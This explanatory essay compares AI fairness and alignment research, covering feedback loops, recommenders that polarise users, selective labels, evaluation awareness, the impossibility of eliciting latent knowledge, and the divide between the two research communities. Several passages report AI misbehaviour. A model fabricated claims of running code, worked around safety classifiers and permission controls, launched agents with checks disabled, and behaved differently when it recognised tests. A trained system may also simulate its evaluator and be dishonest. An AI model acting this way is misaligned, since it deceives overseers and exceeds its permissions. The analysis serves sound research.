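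The optimum can also be harmful, because the loss function measures only prediction error. Predicting that nobody will default and predicting that everyone will both give an error of 0.2, but the first leads to a default rate of 20 percent and the second to a rate of 80 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits present conditions, from steering, which moves people towards conditions where prediction is easier. Steering can reduce a bank's prediction error even if it causes most borrowers to default.

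Alignment researchers have met the same difficulty when studying oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster normally gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. But in the bank's example, the only honest prediction gets the worst score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that under a strictly proper rule, a prediction is performatively stable exactly when it equals the outcome it causes. The paper therefore examines ways to get honest predictions by making them stable, including repeated retraining and prediction markets in which each trader has little influence.

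*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers asking an oracle for a separate prediction for each action its reader might take. A prediction affects the outcome only through the reader's action, so specifying the action in each prediction removes that effect. But the oracle could still misreport some of these predictions to influence which action the reader chooses. To prevent this, the paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors.

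### Recommenders that change their users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to study how recommenders steer users. User tampering occurs when a recommender manipulates a person's opinions to earn more engagement later. The paper's diagram includes the user's hidden interests as well as the usual record of clicks, because people may click on the same things for different reasons. For example, one student may click on articles about campus politics because she likes politics, and another because his friends are in the photographs. As in the earlier recommender diagram, this one allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's later interests.

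Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. A recommender "exploits" it if, in some situation, the same training would have produced a different recommendation had recommendations not affected interests. The second definition is a counterfactual test of the training process, whereas counterfactual fairness tests a finished prediction.

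They distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the function that calculates its reward. A recommender that polarizes its users changes the users themselves but not the rule for counting their clicks. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering don't work for user tampering because they require that the hidden quantity they protect has no effect on what the agent observes. A recommender has to observe clicks, which depend on users' interests.

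One remedy that could carry over is to reward the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original interests, as Everitt and colleagues suggested. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date, so someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political articles.

In their simulation, a program using Q-learning made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others at first. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, an assumption based on studies of social media. The program learned a strategy with three phases:

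1. Profiling: test the user's reactions, mostly during the first quarter of the recommendations.
2. Polarizing: show mainly articles from the opposing side during the second quarter, despite the low click rate.
3. Harvesting: show articles from the user's own side for the rest of the session.

The program used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training data, but not on the centrist, whose interests it could not change. The researchers had built polarization into the simulation, so the result does not show that real recommenders would have the same opportunity. More surprisingly, the program gained little from the strategy. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

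### Separate routes to the same problem

Kasirzadeh and Evans don't cite work on strategic classification or performative prediction, even in the version published in 2023. They build on incentive analysis and Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the critique of counterfactual fairness discussed earlier, so she knew fairness research well. Hardt co-wrote the paper that introduced equalized odds. These facts suggest that the two accounts of feedback developed largely separately, although missing citations can't prove it.

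The work on honest oracles borrowed from performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites Perdomo's paper for the central concept, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* adopts that paper's definition of stability. Performative prediction is a general theory of machine learning by researchers who also work on fairness, so this link between the fields is looser than the spread of measurement theory. Obermeyer and colleagues' paper on proxy labels cites no alignment research in its main reference list. The clearest joint work from 2025 and 2026 draws on measurement theory.

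The accounts of feedback also differ in what they count as success. In performative prediction, the organization that deploys a model usually wants the lowest performative risk, and steering is one legitimate way to get it. For Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender that raises its reward by steering users has failed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner come closer to that concern with performative power, which measures how far a firm could move people, on average, through the actions open to it:

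P = max over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is person u's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. In one illustration, they combine an experiment on search rankings with assumed traffic shares and estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the visits to a competing shopping site.

Performative power measures how much a platform can change its users' behavior, whether or not training rewards such changes. A causal influence diagram can identify an incentive to change users, but not how much they would change. An auditor of a recommender would need both, since a strong incentive matters little if users barely respond, and a platform with great power over its users may have no incentive to change their opinions.

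## Where do the two problems differ so much that a shared tool stops working?

Every tool that fairness and alignment researchers share relies on facts about the problem, such as a variable someone can name or an outcome someone can check. A lender can usually supply these facts. A developer trying to control a capable AI agent often can't, and the tool may then produce a reassuring number that means little. The table lists five important differences. In the last row, the tool fails on the fairness problem instead.

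| Typical fairness problem | Harder alignment problem | Tool that fails | Assumption that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law or the auditor lists the attribute | Nobody may know which variable matters | Concept erasure and swap tests | Someone can name and label the variable |
| Harm builds up over many decisions | One failure may be too many | Limits on average cost | Good outcomes offset bad ones, and failures are common enough to measure |
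| A scoring model behaves the same when tested | An agent may recognize a test | Held-out safety tests | Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |
| Outcomes often become known | Nobody may be able to check an answer | Training on feedback | Feedback stays correct wherever people use the system |
| Remedies often lie in institutions and law | Designers look for remedies in the system itself | Numerical criteria for a model's output | Correcting the model corrects the outcome |

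### A variable nobody has named

Anti-discrimination laws list the attributes they protect, so an auditor knows to test for bias by swapping the names on a résumé. LEACE and the edit that Karvonen and Marks used against hiring bias both work only with examples already labelled by group.

An alignment researcher may not know whether a model's bad behaviour depends on a user's apparent expertise, on a deadline in the prompt, or on something that has no name. Testing many candidates also produces false alarms. With 1,000 irrelevant features and a 5 percent false alarm rate, about 50 will seem to matter. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against race and gender bias failed in realistic prompts, even though these biases are relatively well understood. They worry that biases that get less scrutiny may be both common and hard to detect.

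Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a search that doesn't start from a list. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into text, and an AI investigator looks for places where this text differs from what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model reported that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's text described the passage as fabricated. However, Anthropic applied the method only to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the method could not find behaviour that the monitoring had missed.

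Some fairness researchers have also begun to search for unknown situations in which models show bias. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rewrite questions to find the ones that draw out the most bias, but they take the groups as given.

### Averages and single failures

A lender's records can reveal a 10-percentage-point gap in approval rates after about 1,000 decisions per group, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 5 points. Severe failures of an AI agent may be far rarer, and they barely change an average harm score like the one HC-RLHF limits. If one answer in a million has a harm score of 10,000, it adds only 0.01 to the average.

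A developer could limit the probability of the severe failure instead, as the Seldonian framework allows. But ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95 percent confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure. An agent with that rate would still fail ten times a day on average if it performed ten million tasks a day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses this kind of accumulation to argue that success on a narrow task does not establish safety at scale.

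For example, when Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, a test with 4,000 prompts would have a 67 percent chance of producing no such case.

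Fairness, too, concerns individual decisions as well as averages. An employer that fires one person because of her race has broken the law, even if its other decisions are balanced. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) also moves away from plain averages by sorting nine uses of language models into three levels of severity, so that a biased decision in surgery counts for more than a biased summary. The result is still a weighted average, so it needs enough cases at each level.

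### Systems that can recognize a test

A scoring model returns the same score for the same application whether an auditor or a loan officer submits it. Strategic classification deals with people who adapt to the model that scores them, but a capable agent may itself adapt to whoever is testing it.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5 percent of real tasks and 5 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 1 percent. More test cases will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number, and the agent will pass a held-out test with a limit of 2 percent.

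Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked it questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best, and newer ones have come out since.

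This shows an ability that a model might not use unless asked. Other evidence comes from the models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could use them to separate test prompts from real ones in each of the six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* finds that this internal signal grows with model size across 15 models.

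Some evidence also suggests that the signal affects behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning. A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In some of Anthropic's transcripts, the readouts suggested that the model had represented its surroundings as fake, and it took an unauthorized action anyway. Because the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct the result by adding a fixed safety margin.

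Erasure is useful again here because researchers can name and label the variable "being tested". Li and colleagues cite several studies in which weakening or strengthening this signal changed safety-related behaviour. An evaluator can use such an edit to estimate how a model would behave if it did not detect the test, provided the edit changes nothing else.

Fairness tests of language models have a related problem. Tang (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, reports that superficial wording choices in the questions explain most of the variation in scores on standard fairness tests. Tang proposes instead placing models in conversations with one another, varying the identities they present, and measuring how firmly each holds its position and how readily it accepts a peer's. In the 8 million transcripts, particular models showed stable patterns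 of unequal treatment. Sensitivity to wording differs from recognizing a test, but in both cases a score from an artificial setting may not carry over to real use.

### Loans never granted

Fairness researchers can't always check outcomes either. A bank that denies a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a court that detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation.

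Suppose that 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, but loan officers have approved 90 of them in group 1 and only 50 in group 0. The bank now evaluates a new model:

| Applicants who would repay | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by officers | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 81 | 45 |
| Rejected by officers | 10 | 50 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 5 | 10 |
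| Model's approval rate in the bank's records | 90% | 90% |
| Model's true approval rate | 86% | 55% |

The model rejects almost half of the creditworthy applicants in group 0. In the bank's records, it still appears to treat creditworthy applicants in both groups equally, because the bank can't observe repayment by people it never lent to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found this kind of distortion in evaluations of real credit-scoring algorithms.

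One response is to choose a criterion that doesn't use outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can calculate demographic parity from decisions alone. Another is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Lenders call this reject inference, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. This method works only if rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same recorded features, and it fails if loan officers noticed something that the records omit.

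The bank can also obtain the missing outcomes by lending to a random 5 percent of the people it would otherwise reject. Each observed outcome can then stand for 20 rejected applicants. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) develops an approach based on this kind of exploration. The bank will lose money on some of these loans. A court could obtain its missing outcomes by releasing defendants at random, but it would take a more serious risk.

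### Answers an overseer can't check

An overseer of an advanced AI system may have no way to get the label. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it knows even when its developers can't observe the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams.

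In one of their examples, a system labels code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer provides the feedback. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the system's answer and E the engineer's judgement. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. When the engineer can't see Y directly, Y can affect the reward only through E.

An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′,

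where o is what the system observes and the probabilities come from its own causal model of the world. So an honest answer can be false. A referee who relies on a linesman with a 99 percent record is honest when he repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes.

Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 training examples correctly. An honest system and an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the engineer will say, both earn the full reward. After training, both receive code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest system labels it incorrect, and the simulator labels it correct. The developers can't tell from the training record which of the two systems they have.

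The impossibility theorem generalizes this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere, a training method that may return any system that performs optimally in training may produce the simulator. The proof compares a goal that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both goals have the same optimal policies while the evaluator is always right, so the method may return a system that pursues agreement everywhere. That system will be dishonest wherever the evaluator errs.

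The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally in training is then dishonest. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, a system that reports this bug loses reward. Fairness researchers call this label bias. If supervisors rate women two points too low, a model that accurately imitates them will also rate women two points too low. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

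Several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so dropping them would be unlikely to help the developers. These assumptions are that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question is about the value of one variable, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that an answer does not affect what it describes, so it does not cover the self-fulfilling predictions studied under performative prediction.

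Indifference is the assumption most open to challenge. The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely one is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the result would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest systems, though nobody has shown how to build one. Developers could also use information beyond behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to reward a system according to what its activations represent. Better instruments also help by making hidden facts observable, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

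The theorem also shows a limit of incentive analysis. Everitt and colleagues' tests determine what a given reward favours, but when two goals favour the same behaviour throughout training, no analysis of the reward can show which one the system will pursue afterwards.

Random lending works for the bank because it breaks the link between past decisions and missing outcomes. The engineer has no equivalent, because judging a random sample of the hardest programs would only add more of the engineer's own errors to the data. Sometimes a flaw reveals itself later, as when faulty code crashes, and developers can then use the outcome as a label. Waiting does not help with flaws that stay hidden, or with a failure so serious that learning of it afterwards is too late.

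### What abstraction leaves out

In the cases so far, the tools fail because alignment lacks something that fairness problems usually provide. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that many of the same tools fail in fairness research too. Computer scientists describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings, such as a court or a workplace. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of those surroundings, and that calling a model "fair" by itself is an error. They describe five traps that follow from this error.

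The framing trap is the mistake of leaving people out of the system being analyzed. Suppose a risk assessment tool recommends releasing 70 percent of defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows all of these recommendations in the first group but only 80 percent of them in the second, and detains everyone else. The release rates are then 70 and 56 percent, so the court's decisions violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it.

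The portability trap is moving a solution from one setting to another where it may not fit. When an employer screens résumés, wrongly accepting a candidate may lead only to an extra interview, while a wrong "high risk" rating can keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues single out *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* as an example of portable design because its method can wrap any classifier, which also makes it convenient.

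The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the whole concept. Under the four-fifths rule, a low selection rate for one group only begins a legal argument. The employer can reply that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the person suing can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. One firm can therefore be liable while another with identical selection rates is not. Elections, court cases and campaigns also change the meaning of discrimination, and a fixed definition can't capture those changes.

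The remaining two traps concern how a tool changes the setting it is used in and whether anyone should build it. Defendants have a reason to lie when the COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested. Judges who see risk scores may come to give danger more weight than rehabilitation, simply because danger is given a score. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence, without scoring anybody. Selbst and colleagues recommend first considering whether to build a tool at all.

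### Does the critique apply to alignment?

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps directly to AI safety and recommends the same reversed order of questions. Großmann argues more broadly that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together through competition and feedback. Großmann also uses debiasing to show that even a narrow target is contested. Tolga Bolukbasi's method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from word embeddings but kept the one between "queen" and "female", a choice that did not come from a formula. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds a political objection, citing the view that a focus on controlling dangerous models helps companies avoid accountability for how people use them.

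These arguments are strong when the question is whose values a chatbot should follow, or what it should tell a user about race, but they are weaker for some other failures. An agent that turns off permission checks has misbehaved under almost any theory of justice. The checks are a company's rules, but the company can state them precisely enough to test. A risk score also has no effect until a judge acts on it, whereas an agent can delete files or send money itself. When fewer people stand between a model and its effects, the model's own behaviour determines more of the outcome.

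The available remedies differ for a similar reason. A court can order a bank to reconsider an application or pay compensation because someone can discover the wrong and at least partly repair it. Institutions have to act before irreversible harm occurs, just as a user has to press a shutdown button in time. Such institutions have begun to appear. Anthropic's *System Card* describes outside testing that informs the company's release decisions, under a framework the company wrote to comply with rules in California and the European Union. The same document reports results on BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes, alongside the alignment assessment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints, some of which cover bias, and notes that researchers often take these constraints from existing datasets without checking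 whether they suit the people affected.

Selbst and colleagues do not reject formal methods, and a good reason to keep them is that writing a model down can expose an assumption that is easy to miss in ordinary language. To draw their diagrams, Friedl and colleagues had to specify who a fact was hidden from, which Christiano and colleagues had left open. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives an example from hiring. A firm that women know not to apply to can look fair if an auditor compares its hires with its applicants. To build a causal model, the auditor has to state which population the comparison is about, and sensitivity analysis then shows how much the result depends on who was missing.

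But a model exposes only assumptions about the things its author included. If a diagram of a risk score omits the judge, nothing in the diagram shows that the judge is missing. Selbst and colleagues advise drawing the boundary to include at least one social element as well as the technical one. A modeller could do this by adding the judge's decision to the diagram, and a pilot study could measure how often judges accept the recommendation in each group. The right to challenge a score is harder to express as a variable. For that, Selbst and colleagues suggest a formal procedure in which a defence lawyer can dispute the result before the judge, citing errors in the data or the defendant's own circumstances.

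## Why have the two research communities worked together so little?

Some methods, such as Seldonian algorithms, passed from fairness research to alignment research because the same people worked in both. Two recent studies measured contact between the wider AI ethics and AI safety communities. AI ethics includes fairness research as well as work on subjects such as privacy and labour, while AI safety includes alignment research as well as work on subjects such as misuse and technical robustness.

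### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that weren't mainly about either topic. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

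In a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of links joined two people from the same community. Each link connects two people who had written a paper together, and each author was assigned to a community by combining the scores of their papers.

But 51 percent of these authors had a mixed label, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted mixed authors' links. Their other results give part of the answer. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stayed within the community. For every 100 links between the communities, those figures imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and

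(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

This matches the published total and leaves no links for a third group, so the calculation must have either ignored the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one side. Ignoring their links would leave out the people most likely to connect the communities.

If the authors in this two-group network had chosen partners without regard to community, about half of the links would have joined people from the same community. The observed share is much higher, but some of the difference comes from how authors are labeled. Each author's label is based on their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label even if neither prefers to work within a community. For example, if two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of the evidence for each person's label comes from the same paper. Roytburg and Miller tested their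 result by shuffling the labels among authors, which does not correct for this.

The keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "validation" and "interpretability", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". In a test on 225 papers the researchers had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41 percent for the safety list and 56 percent for the ethics list. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined the label of every remaining paper.

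According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is 86.4 percent when the labels are shuffled, so almost all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect many others.

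Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links connects:

| Pair | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One safety and one ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of the pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher would have been within reach, so there is some separation between the groups. But by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which is not what we would expect if the two groups were tightly knit.

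### Who discusses the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. Their ethics collection contains all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for the safety collection they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 by selected organizations and individuals.

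A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how directly it engages with the tensions between the fields and how far it integrates their concerns. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
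| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4 percent of papers were disengaged and only 59 were critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a low score doesn't show a refusal. Someone who writes about sampling error in fairness measures may have no reason to mention loss of control. The study also doesn't compare these fields with another neighbouring pair, so we can't tell whether 95.4 percent is unusually high.

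To check the model's scores, the researchers rated all 172 papers that it had first placed in the three rarer modes, and 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own ratings if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the model had influenced the revised ratings, so these figures no longer measure independent agreement.

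The sample of 100 is also small for a group of about 3,400 disengaged papers. If the model put just 2 percent of them there by mistake, that would be 68 papers, more than the total number of bridging papers.

The ethics collection also contains everything from two conferences, while the researchers selected the safety collection for its focus on safety and included preprints. The ethics collection omits fairness research from general machine learning conferences, such as the original paper on counterfactual fairness.

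None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness to unusual inputs and attacks, while 20 percent of disengaged papers did. At that rate, we would expect about 12 bridging papers on the topic, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Bridging papers concentrated on values. About 31 percent dealt with moral reasoning and 25 percent with reward modelling, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers for each topic.

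Even so, some fairness research addresses robustness. Garg and colleagues presented their work on toxic comments at AIES and borrowed a training penalty from research on adversarial attacks. They could do this without discussing AI safety as a field or working with anyone in it. Neither study measures whether researchers borrow formal tools in this way. Measuring it would require tracing the citations that papers give when they introduce a method, and Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal.

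Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts in their two collections have become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making all scientific prose more uniform.

### Origins, venues and funders

The two fields grew out of different traditions. AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and social research on technology. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a superintelligent system could escape human control. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking.

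*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave the community a large amount of money. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

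These differences plausibly reduce contact. A student who discovers alignment research through a forum may never attend FAccT, and a fairness researcher may never read the forum. Neither of the two large studies tests this explanation, though. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funders and university departments for the divide, but their data cover only conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding as an open question.

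Separate funding does not always keep one community from using the other's methods. An alignment grant supported most of the team that developed causal tracing, which built on a method from research on gender bias.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics consider AI safety's priorities harmful to their own work. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and encouraging a race to build harmful systems. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present, a position that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The underlying argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so spending them on speculative dangers leaves less for people whom AI systems already harm, many of them in marginalized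 groups.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable they thought AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they separately rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The third used all three measures.

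Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, their ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce that drop. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

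*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, treats these results as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Her wording is closer to what the experiments support, because they measured survey participants' opinions after a few headlines, not the decisions of funders, researchers or governments. A person can worry more about both kinds of risk at once, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both alignment research and fairness research. Whether fairness research loses money when a foundation funds alignment depends on what the foundation would otherwise have funded. If it would have spent the money on preventing pandemics, fairness research has lost nothing. Neither the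 two large studies nor the survey experiments measured this.

The dispute may also discourage collaboration, whoever is right, though open hostility is rare in the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 confrontational papers, 26 of them from the ethics side. They also used a language model to record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengaged group took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions, 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were qualified acceptance and 1.4 percent were outright objections. The researchers did not independently check the model's coding. Their data also omit social media and forums, where they think hasty exchanges can harden the division.

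### Is ethics research hard to turn into engineering?

A complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that AI ethics recommendations are too vague to implement. An engineer told that a model should be "just" or "inclusive" still has to decide what to measure and which part of the training procedure to change.

This criticism is wrong about fairness research in general. Demographic parity is a single equation, and the reductions approach can enforce it during training. The criticism is stronger against proposals such as giving affected communities a say in a system's design. But Selbst and colleagues argue that harm can come from how a court uses a risk score. In that case, the remedy may be to change the court's procedures, and the fact that a software team can't implement it wouldn't count against it.

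Alignment researchers have the same difficulty with "human values", which are no easier to write down than justice. RLHF avoids writing them down by learning from comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that the harms fairness researchers study attract more interest from the other community than their methods do. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's three rarer modes, 42 to 50 percent of papers discussed discrimination and related harms, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 percent discussed methods for fairness and inclusive design, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers. These differences point the same way in all three modes, but they are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

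### Whose values count

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that AI safety should also cover threats to human rights, social justice and democracy. They wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of those values (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). On this view, a model that follows its owner's wishes is still unsafe if the owner uses it to exploit workers.

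Ahmed raised a related concern at a Stanford workshop described in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. She said that shared ideas had made the safety community very effective at recruiting people and spreading its work. But because of this homogeneity, people outside the group may have little influence on what counts as a risk. Researchers' backgrounds can affect which problems they try to solve, even though a proof about reward hacking is equally valid whoever writes it.

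At the same workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used the safety community's mathematics to argue for wider participation. Optimizing a proxy can damage whatever the proxy leaves out. Suppose a city trains a traffic system to minimize drivers' delays. If nobody asks pedestrians what they need, the best policy for drivers may leave pedestrians waiting indefinitely. Consulting them would therefore serve fairness and also help correct a misspecified objective.

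Consulting people doesn't by itself settle which preferences should take priority, as the voting examples showed. At the workshop, Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected that alignment research assumes a single set of human desires that an AI system can depart from. Someone has to choose how to combine conflicting values, and researchers can disagree about that choice even if they accept the same theorems.

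### Joint work

Carey and Everitt, known for incentive analysis, wrote the paper on introduced unfairness with Chiappa, who had worked on path-specific fairness. Lazar helped organize the Stanford workshop, which tried to bring the wider communities together. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public wrote a "constitution", a set of principles for training a language model. The model trained on it did modestly better on bias benchmarks than one trained on principles researchers had written. Nathan Lambert cautioned that nobody fully understands what such training changes, and that it may come too late to remove biases a model acquired earlier. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also looks for projects where the groups' aims overlap, while acknowledging that their priorities have led to conflict.

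The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) provides a more permanent meeting place. But Roytburg and Miller, whose paper was accepted at its second conference in 2026, point out that even this association's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. Researchers from the two fields can then attend the same conference without discussing each other's work, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence.

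Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest benchmarks that test both resistance to jailbreaks and fairness between groups. Finally, they propose using interpretability methods to audit models for bias, as Karvonen and Marks have already done in their work on hiring.

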